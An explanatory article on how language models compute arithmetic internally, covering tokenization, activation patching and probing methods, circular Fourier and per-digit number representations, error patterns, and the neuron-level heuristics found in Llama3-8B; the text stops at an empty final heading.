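# How language models do arithmetic internally, and what the pattern of their errors says about what they know

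## What happens when a language model answers a sum without written working?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing well. They don't program the rules of arithmetic into it, yet a model that has learned only to predict text will usually complete "226 - 68 =" with "158". Since about 2023, researchers have been examining the internal computations of such models to find out how they do this.

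A model can get to 158 by writing out intermediate steps, each of which becomes part of the text it continues from. It can also hand the sum to a calculator, usually by writing a short program for other software to run. Or it can write the result immediately, with no steps and no calculator. This is called a direct answer, and everything below is about direct answers unless stated otherwise.

It can be hard to tell from a model's reply which of these has happened. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to add long numbers and "Write just the answer". Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew. But some of the models were reasoning models, which can work through steps before the visible reply begins. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually ran a short Python script, and erred when it skipped the tool or miscopied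 the result. A short reply is therefore weak evidence that a model answered directly. Most research on models' internals avoids this problem by looking only at the first thing a model writes after the equals sign.

### From the prompt to the answer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) followed the prompt "226 - 68 =" through one of them, Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights.

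A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Llama3-8B has a separate token for every number of up to three digits, so the prompt becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. For each token the model looks up a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after layer *n* as a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

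stream after layer *n* = starting vector + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + … + (attention *n* + MLP *n*)

Because the parts only ever add to the stream, a researcher can ask what each of them contributed to the final vector.

Two kinds of component add vectors to the model's residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

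Llama3-8B predicts the answer at the equals sign, so it must first copy the numbers and the operator there from earlier positions. Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads that do most of this copying for all four basic operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Performance did not drop when the researchers blocked any earlier flow of information into the positions these heads read from, so each head copies the content of a single token rather than a partly computed result.

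The calculation happens in the MLPs from about layer 16 to the last layer, 32. Many neurons there respond to simple patterns in the numbers, and each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, including 158.

At the end, the model turns the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of 158 is 3 higher than that of 157, then 158 is about 20 (*e*³) times as probable. The software around the model picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The run from input tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model needs one forward pass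 for each token of the answer, and each pass takes as input the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already found the same route as Llama's in GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, and checked it in three others. Early layers process the numbers, attention carries them to the last token, and later MLPs write the result there.

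### The leading digit comes first

People who add on paper start from the right, because carries move from right to left. Models write from left to right. To write 158 one digit at a time, a model must choose the 1 before it has written the 5 or the 8. That first digit can depend on digits further to the right. For example, 226 − 26 is 200, but 226 − 27 is 199. In a longer sum, the last digits can affect the whole answer, as when 49,998 + 50,001 gives 99,999 but 49,999 + 50,001 gives 100,000.

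Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) formalised this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. Any procedure that writes a sum from the first digit to the last needs all the digits of both numbers before it starts, whereas one that works from the last digit needs only the two digits in the column and the incoming carry at each step. They then trained a very small transformer, with about 10.6 million weights, on three-digit additions. Its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85 per cent when answers were in the usual order, even after 10,000 examples, but it learned to add almost perfectly from around 2,500 when the answers were reversed.

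Writing the answer in reverse, lowest digit first, makes the task easier, but it does not make a network add the way a pupil does on paper. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers trained to add four numbers at a time learned the higher digits before the lower ones, whichever order the answers were written in. In ordinary use, the highest digit comes first, so a large model has to anticipate whether a carry from digits it has not yet written will reach the one it is writing, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) point out in *The Lookahead Limitation*.

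### How many digits make a token

Llama3-8B writes the answer to "226 - 68 =" as a single token, so the order of writing the digits doesn't matter. The model produces all three digits together and has to do the borrowing within one forward pass. Whether an answer fits in one token depends on the tokenizer, and developers have made different choices.

Older tokenizers applied the same compression method to numbers as to words. As a result, 710 might have its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary while 711 did not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Two more regular schemes have since become common. The Qwen models and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*).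 Bie and colleagues report that GPT-4o and GPT-5 use the three-digit scheme and Gemma 3 uses the single-digit one. For closed models, they inferred the scheme from how the reported token count rises with a number's length, which suggests three digits per token for Claude Opus 4.1 and one for Gemini 2.5.

Tokenizers with three-digit tokens usually split a long number into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people place commas from the right. Singh and Strouse compared the two groupings on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They added commas to make the tokenizer split the numbers from the right.

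| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| 3529456 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum: 11831536 | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

In the left-hand column, the first token of each operand counts ten-thousands, but the first token of the answer counts hundred-thousands because the answer is one digit longer, so the tokens don't line up. GPT-3.5 got only about 8 per cent of sums like this right, where the answer was longer than both operands. Other separators worked about as well as commas, so the benefit did not depend on using commas. More generally, as *IGC* (2025) observes of Llama 3.1, a tokenizer that cuts from the left makes a digit's place value depend on the length of the whole number, and the model has to work that out from elsewhere in the text.

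### How researchers look inside

Three methods supply most of the evidence about what goes on between the tokens and the probabilities.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another prompt, to see whether the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, could run "226 - 68 =" with one component's activation taken from "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, that component matters to the answer. Stolfo and colleagues also paired sums that had different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The MLPs around layer 20 of GPT-J had a strong effect when the result changed and a much weaker one when it stayed at 32, which suggests that they write the result. The attention components had their effect in much the same layers in both cases, as expected if they carry the operands. Putting an activation from a working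 run into a spoiled one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns against confusing the two.

Ablation removes a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average, to see how the model performs without it. Zero is the simplest choice, but, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, it typically puts the network in a state unlike any it met in training. In their main test, Nikankin and colleagues used averages to ablate everything in Llama3-8B except the MLPs and a small set of attention heads (six for subtraction). The model kept about 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

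A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. In Llama3-8B, a probe could identify the right answer with high accuracy only at the last token position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

Probes need the most caution, because they show that information is present but not whether the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that, in networks trained on artificial data, probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise that could not have helped with the task. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe's result as a correlation until an intervention, such as patching, shows that changing the activation changes the output.

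### A table, an algorithm or many partial rules

A memorised table is the simplest explanation for how a model answers a sum, but it can't explain sums of long numbers. A model might have stored "226 - 68 = 158" from its training data and look it up, but there are too many long sums for any training data to cover. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of them, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 share an entry. Even if every token in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens contained a different sum, the corpus would cover fewer than three in every million of those pairs.

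For short numbers, counting the possible sums can't rule out a memorized table. Nikankin and colleagues mostly worked with operands from 0 to 300, which gives 90,601 pairs per operation, and a large model could plausibly store that many. The evidence against a table therefore has to come from experiments. Lee and colleagues withheld 500 randomly chosen numbers from their small transformer during training, and the version that wrote its answers in reverse still added those numbers correctly, even though a table would have had no entries for them.

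The second candidate is a general algorithm, a procedure like column addition that works for any numbers of any length. Transformers can learn something close to one. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small networks on addition alone and found that in those with two layers, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second, attention determines which columns need a carried one, and the final MLP adds it. He reports only suggestive evidence for the same arrangement in three large language models. A network can also add numbers it has never seen without having a general algorithm. The transformers that Lee and colleagues trained failed on lengths absent from their training data, even when the only missing length fell between lengths they had seen.

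A third possibility is that the model combines many partial rules. Each rule covers some feature of the problem, such as the rough size of the result or whether it is even, and no single rule yields the answer. The model reaches the right number because that number satisfies more of the rules, or satisfies them more strongly, than any other. Nikankin and colleagues argue for an explanation of this kind. The three explanations are not strictly exclusive, since one model could store the most common sums and treat the rest differently, but they predict different mistakes. If the model fails because a sum is missing from a stored table, there is no particular reason for its wrong answer to be close to the right one, whereas a wrong answer produced by partial rules should tend to be right in some respects.

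### Credence and calibration

Partial rules lead to partial confidence, which two terms from probability help to describe. A credence is the probability that a reasoner gives to a statement. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the statements prove true. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent, that is her credence that it will rain. If she gives the same figure on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated at that figure. If it rains on only forty, she is overconfident.

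Unlike the weather, the answer to a sum involves no chance, since 226 − 68 is 158 whether or not anyone has worked it out. But a reasoner who hasn't finished the working can still assign a probability to an answer. Researchers can therefore test a language model as they would a weather forecaster, by collecting the sums for which it gave its chosen answer a probability of about 70 per cent and checking whether it got about 70 per cent of them right.

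## How does a model represent a number?

A token is only an entry in a list, and Llama3-8B's entry for 17 doesn't show that the number is odd or that it is one more than 16. The model has to learn facts like these in training and store them in the token's embedding, the vector it looks up for that token.

Researchers study the embeddings of numbers by putting them in numerical order and tracking how each component rises and falls along the sequence. They use a Fourier transform, which splits the sequence into regular waves and measures the strength of each one. In language models, a few waves are much stronger than the rest, especially those that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

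### Numbers on circles

One can draw a wave that repeats every *T* numbers as a circle with *T* evenly spaced points. Each step up by one number moves 1/*T* of the way round, so after *T* steps the point is back where it started. On a circle of radius 1, the number *n* sits at

(cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*))

A sine and cosine pair of this kind is a Fourier feature, and *T* is its period. It takes both coordinates to fix a point. On the circle of period 10, for example, 3 and 7 have the same cosine (−0.31) and differ only in the sign of their sines. The number 17 has these positions, leaving out complete turns:

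| Period | Part of a turn | Position of 17 | Other numbers at the same point | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | (−1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 and all other odd numbers | 180° |
| 5 | 2/5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, 22, … | 72° |
| 10 | 7/10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 27, 37, … | 36° |
| 100 | 17/100 | (0.48, 0.88) | 117, 217, 317, … | 3.6° |

The circle of period 2 only separates odd numbers from even ones. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, so 17 and 87 fall on the same point. Only the circle of period 100 separates 17 from every other number below 100, but it barely separates 17 from 16 and 18. The straight-line distance between 17 and 18 is 0.06 on that circle, compared with 0.62 on the circle of period 10.

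A model's vectors are not exact, because they carry other information and each layer can add small errors. An error of 2° on the circle of period 100 is enough to turn 17 into 18, while changing the last digit on the circle of period 10 takes an error of more than 18°.

The small circles can make up for the imprecision of the large one. Suppose the large circle only places a number somewhere between 13 and 21. If the circle of period 10 shows that the number ends in 7, it must be 17. This works whenever the large circle is off by less than 5. The circles of period 2 and 5 together also determine the last digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

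*Close enough?* (2026) recounts that Zhou and colleagues had already found this kind of division inside language models in 2024, with long periods for an answer's approximate size and short ones for its remainders.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole vector. It combines the four circles with a straight line, on which a number's position is just its size:

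vector for *a* = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

*C* is a matrix that turns the nine terms in the brackets into the thousands of components of the model's vector. Only eight of the terms contribute, because the sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number. A line with one circle makes an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. Four circles that share one line make what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

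They fitted this formula to three models that add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They found the periods 2, 5 and 10 by taking a Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors after its first layer. They added the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The choice of periods depends somewhat on the range of numbers analysed. The wave of period 2 appeared when they analysed the numbers 0 to 359 but disappeared when they included 360. They kept period 2 because later tests showed that the model uses it.

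The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show that it does. For example, they run GPT-J on 62 + 25 but replace the vector at the token for 62 with the one the helix formula gives for 17. If the formula captures the information GPT-J uses, the logit of 42, the answer to 17 + 25, should rise about as much as it does with the real vector for 17. Over 100 such pairs, the real vector raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. Using the nine directions along which the vectors vary most (their principal components) raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09.

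Several controls support the result. The formula still beat the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It had no effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so it doesn't fit just any data. Removing only the helix from the vector hurt GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

Most of the increase in the logit comes from the circles, which still raised it by 6.83 without the line. That is unsurprising for numbers below 100, since the circle of period 100 already gives their size. A separate calculation suggests that a model would not rely on a line alone because even a line that fits very well is not precise enough to separate neighbouring numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But when they added numbers by adding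 their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent.

The helix is an incomplete description. It did better than the principal components on subtracting 23 and on telling odd from even, but worse on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so GPT-J's vectors seem to hold something else that those last three tasks use. The vectors also change abruptly at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add by rotating the circles, a procedure known as the Clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds addition neurons in Llama with periods from 2 to 100.

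### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 8B represents larger numbers with a separate circle of ten positions for each of the units, tens and hundreds digits, rather than with one representation of the number's value.

They trained a probe for each digit to map the model's vectors for numbers up to 2,000 to points on a circle, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. On numbers not used in training, the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards was 91 per cent. The same method got 67 per cent in base 5 and no more than 16 per cent in the other small bases. A probe that used a single circle of 2,000 positions for the whole number got less than 1 per cent.

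The result doesn't depend on how the tokenizer divides the digits. Mistral 7B's tokenizer splits 375 into three tokens rather than one, yet the probes reached 92 per cent accuracy on that model. Levy and Geva trained Llama's probes only on numerals, but the probes also worked to some extent on number words from "zero" to "fifty", getting 68.6 per cent right at the best layer.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should add or subtract 5, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 15 per cent of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10 per cent for the tens, and came close in about half. Changing the value along a line instead gave the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. So the circles do affect the output,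 although Levy and Geva had to magnify the reversed component 19 times, which is a large disturbance. They accept that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

The two descriptions largely overlap. The circle for the units digit is the circle of period 10. The circle for the tens digit is close to the circle of period 100, except that the position on it moves in steps. For example, 12 and 17 share a point on the tens-digit circle but are 18° apart on the circle of period 100. The digit probes' success doesn't prove that the model's own circles have these steps, because a probe could in principle read the tens digit from the smooth circle too, although 19 and 20 would each be only 1.8° from the boundary between them.

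### Wrong answers and rough size

Levy and Geva began with the errors that Llama 3 8B makes. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, typical wrong answers were like 633 or 823, which each differ from 833 in one digit but are not always close to it in value. If the model were adding slightly noisy values, one would expect errors closer to the right answer, like 831 or 834.

In a test of 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, most of the model's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it was not the last one. GPT-4o made the same kind of error once the sums were long enough for it to fail.

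Errors in multiples of 10 could also come from wrong carries, so they are not conclusive evidence that the model's vectors represent digits separately. With seven numbers to add, up to 6 can carry from the units into the tens. In a second test, which involves no carrying, Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong in 6 per cent of cases when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed. A model that compared positions on a line should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ, because those numbers are at least 100 apart, but Llama made the most.

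Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number as separate digits protects it against noise. If a model stores 120 as a single value, an error of 1 per cent turns it into 121. If it stores the digits separately, an error of 1 per cent in each is too small to change any of them. But when an error is large enough to change a digit, the damage depends on which digit it is. If the correct answer is 833, for example, an answer of 633 has the last two digits right but is 24 per cent too small.

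This complicates the claim that models get the size of an answer right and lose only the exact digits. There is good evidence that models' vectors contain a number's size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B almost perfectly on artificial data (R² above 0.998), but much less well in text from scientific papers (0.51). In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in how far apart the models' vectors for numbers were, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent. But a logarithm tracks proportional differences in size, so a small error in it that is harmless at 20 can span several whole numbers at 800.

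The vectors can therefore contain the size without being precise enough to settle the tens digit, or the model can fail to carry the size intact to the answer. How wrong the answer is seems to depend on the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J added two numbers below 100 and gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. These errors have the right last digit and roughly the right size. In the sums of seven numbers, errors of 100 or more were common enough that we can't assume the leading digit is correct.

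### How precise are the embeddings?

Earlier probes could estimate a number's value from its embedding but rarely recover it exactly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) showed that this imprecision came mostly from the probes. Had the embeddings been too vague to identify numbers, they could have been a source of arithmetic errors.

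Kadlčík and colleagues studied the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. All these models have one token for each number from 0 to 999, so each model has only one embedding of 42, and a probe can't be trained on other examples of it. The researchers therefore gave the probe a fixed pattern of sines and cosines for each number. The probe learned from some of the numbers how embeddings correspond to these patterns, then had to identify numbers left out of its training, choosing from all 1,000. It was almost always right in nearly every model. With shuffled or random vectors, its accuracy was zero.

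This fits with the failure of Levy and Geva's single circle of 2,000 positions, where neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart. A probe that combines many circles with different periods can use the short periods to separate neighbours and the long ones to estimate roughly where the number lies.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings hardly show the sinusoidal pattern, and the probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong, so a model can do accurate arithmetic without a clear sinusoidal pattern in its embeddings.

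Kadlčík and colleagues then looked at how many of the models' errors involved an operand that the probe had misread:

| Model | Additions wrong | Of these, with a misread operand | Subtractions wrong | Of these, with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
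| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often the misread numbers come up, which can be worked out for Llama 3 1B. The probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used operands from 1 to 499, so only the 4 could appear. It appears in 0.4 per cent of all pairs but was involved in 4.61 per cent of the errors, more than ten times its share. In the subtractions, 4, 977 and 999 could all appear. Pairs containing 4, 977 or 999 make up 0.6 per cent of all pairs but only 0.39 per cent of the errors, so there is no sign of an effect in subtraction.

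A direct intervention gives somewhat better evidence that imprecise embeddings cause errors. The researchers adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers until the probe decoded them correctly. Llama 3 1B's error rate then fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving one of them, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications. The test covered only four numbers in one small model, and most of the errors remained. Imprecise embeddings seem to explain a modest share of errors in the Llama models and perhaps a larger share in OLMo 2. The rest must arise later in the model's computation.

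### The same circles in different models

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings across the same three families. When they ranked the waves by strength, the top 63 were the same in every model. The exact figure means little, because they chose 63 as the largest set with perfect agreement, but random word pieces showed no comparable agreement. Because of hardware limits, they left out models with more than 30 billion weights, such as OLMo 2 32B, so "universal" is too strong.

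The circles also last beyond the embedding. In six models reading ordinary text, sinusoidal probes recovered the number with more than 90 per cent accuracy at most layers, and were weakest at the first and last. In Llama 1B, a probe trained on one of the middle layers usually worked on the others too. When a number had several tokens, a probe could also read the second-to-last token from the vector at the last one, with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly beyond three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back, so a model can't rely on the last token alone for a very long number.

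Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether clean sinusoids help a model to answer. They took multiplications and divisions that models had got wrong, and shifted the internal vector towards one that their probe read as the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and 42 per cent of the division errors, depending on the model and layer. Since they supplied the answer, the experiment shows only that later layers can use such a vector. In one test, a probe could read the correct product at some layer in 26.3 per cent of the cases where the model then wrote a wrong one. A trained probe may do part of the calculation itself, but the figure suggests that some errors arise after a model has largely worked out the answer.

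### Why 2, 5 and 10?

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word embeddings that predate large language models. The waves appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A strong wave can therefore come from these frequencies alone, so it doesn't show that a model can tell a number's last digit.

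The reason is that a Fourier transform measures the average difference between groups of numbers, but not how much the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Give each number a single coordinate:

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its last digit)

Suppose a model represents a number by a single value, *A* times its last digit plus *B* times the number formed by the remaining digits, so that 17 becomes 7*A* + *B*. If *B* is tiny compared with *A*, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, and a linear probe can separate them. If *B* is more than nine times *A*, the numbers line up in counting order. Those ending in 7 are then spread along the whole line, and no linear probe can get more than 10.9 per cent of last digits right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The wave of period 10 is equally strong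 in both cases, because its strength depends only on *A*.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several types of network on the same 10 billion tokens and scored linear probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Much of the transformer's score depended on the surrounding text. When they replaced each text's numbers with a run of numbers from other texts, the score fell to 29. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to chance, but the waves remained.

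Large pretrained models pass this stricter test for 2, 5 and 10, but not for every remainder. The scores for single-token numbers were:

| Remainder after dividing by | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

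The preference for 2, 5 and 10 comes from writing numbers in base 10. Fu and colleagues trained small transformers only on six-digit addition. In base 10, the networks learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that 10 and 15, unlike 16, each split into two smaller factors with no common divisor greater than 1, so a network can solve the addition as two smaller problems.

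The tokenizer also affects whether a network learns remainders. Networks trained on nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens learned them almost perfectly. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, so the network has to drop any carry out of the three-digit group. Networks trained only on sums that fit in one token never have to do this, and probes for the remainders stayed near chance.

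A model can use a remainder to rule out wrong answers only if its vectors contain that remainder in a usable form. Llama-3-8B's vectors do contain the last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10, in such a form. But its embeddings barely contain the remainder after dividing by 9, which people use to check long sums by hand because it depends on every digit.

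## What do the neurons that produce the answer respond to?

By the middle layers of Llama3-8B, the vectors contain a number's last digit, its rough size and a few of its remainders. The MLPs in the second half of the network then turn two such numbers into one answer. Nikankin and colleagues examined these MLPs neuron by neuron and found that most of the important neurons respond to a simple property of the problem, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

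They studied four models that had been through general training only, with no extra practice in arithmetic. Both operands ran from 0 to 300, and the answer had to fit in a single token, which limits it to 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. On these sums the models' accuracy was:

| | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
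| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores make the two weaker models look better than they are, because the researchers counted only the whole part of a quotient, which is 0 for about half of the divisions. They were also looking for the neurons behind correct answers, so they used only problems that the model got right. For Pythia, the findings on subtraction therefore come from the 4 per cent of subtraction problems that it answered correctly.

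### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues first patched one MLP or attention head at a time with its output from another sum. They scored each component by how far the patch moved the probabilities of the two answers:

effect = ½ × [(new *P*(other) − old *P*(other)) / old *P*(other) + (old *P*(right) − new *P*(right)) / new *P*(right)]

Here "right" is the answer to the original sum and "other" is the answer to the second one. If a swap raises the probability of the other answer from 1 to 3 per cent and lowers that of 158 from 90 to 45 per cent, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

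Most of the MLPs had a large effect, but few attention heads did. Researchers call the components that matter for a task a circuit. In Llama3-8B, the circuit for addition, subtraction or division consists of the MLPs and six attention heads, while multiplication needs 20 heads.

The 96 per cent of performance that remained when the researchers ablated everything else is the circuit's faithfulness. The measure starts from a ratio, the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. This ratio is 1 whenever the model answers correctly. Faithfulness then compares three versions of the model:

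faithfulness = (ratio with the circuit only − ratio with everything ablated) / (ratio for the whole model − ratio with everything ablated)

If the ratio is 1 for the whole model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 0.968 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (0.968 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.96. The actual figure for Llama3-8B is an average of 0.90 for multiplication and between 0.96 and 0.98 for each of the other operations. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of sums right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is still 0.95, but the model will usually write the wrong answer.

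The researchers then patched individual neurons in the MLPs from layer 16 onwards, where the answer takes shape. Very few had a large effect. The circuit remained highly faithful when they kept only 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, and fixed the rest at their average values. The operations use partly different neurons. On average, two operations shared 54 per cent of their combined neurons, so the researchers analysed each operation separately, with 3,200 neurons for each.

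The first MLP in the network processes each operand separately and adds information to that operand's vector. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Later neurons can use these features.

### Five kinds of pattern

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream determines its effect. To study when neurons fire, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid with one operand on each axis. A neuron that responds to the size of one operand makes a horizontal or vertical band. One that responds to the size of the sum makes a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum, such as 100 + 150 and 150 + 100, lie along a diagonal.

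To study the second, they used the Logit Lens, a method that applies the model's final step to a single vector and lists the tokens whose logits it would raise most. They sorted the patterns into five types, all of which appear in Llama3-8B:

| Type | Example of when a neuron fires | Some of the numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Addition with a result from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
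| Remainder | Subtraction with a result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Digit pattern | Addition with a 6 in the tens place of the result | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | Subtraction of a number from itself | 0, 000 |
| Several results | Division with a result of 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

Neurons of the first three types can respond to either an operand or the result. When a neuron responds to a property of the result, its vector often raises the matching answers directly, as in the table. When it responds to one operand, its vector often has no obvious connection with any answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires when both operands of an addition are below about 100, yet the numbers its vector raises most are 922, 169, 322 and 258. The researchers think that such neurons supply features for later layers to use.

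This division seems to follow the depth of the network. Nikankin and colleagues published sixteen labelled neurons, picked at random, four for each operation. Five of the six in layers 16 and 17 respond to an operand. All ten from later layers have at least one label that concerns the result.

Some of the remainders are unexpected. One multiplication neuron fires for multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it raises most are all multiples of 13, including 585, 936 and 546. The model could have learned these multiples individually, since there are only 24 of them from 0 to 300. That would explain how a later neuron can pick them out even though Fu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's embeddings barely contain the remainders for 7 and 9.

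### How good are the labels?

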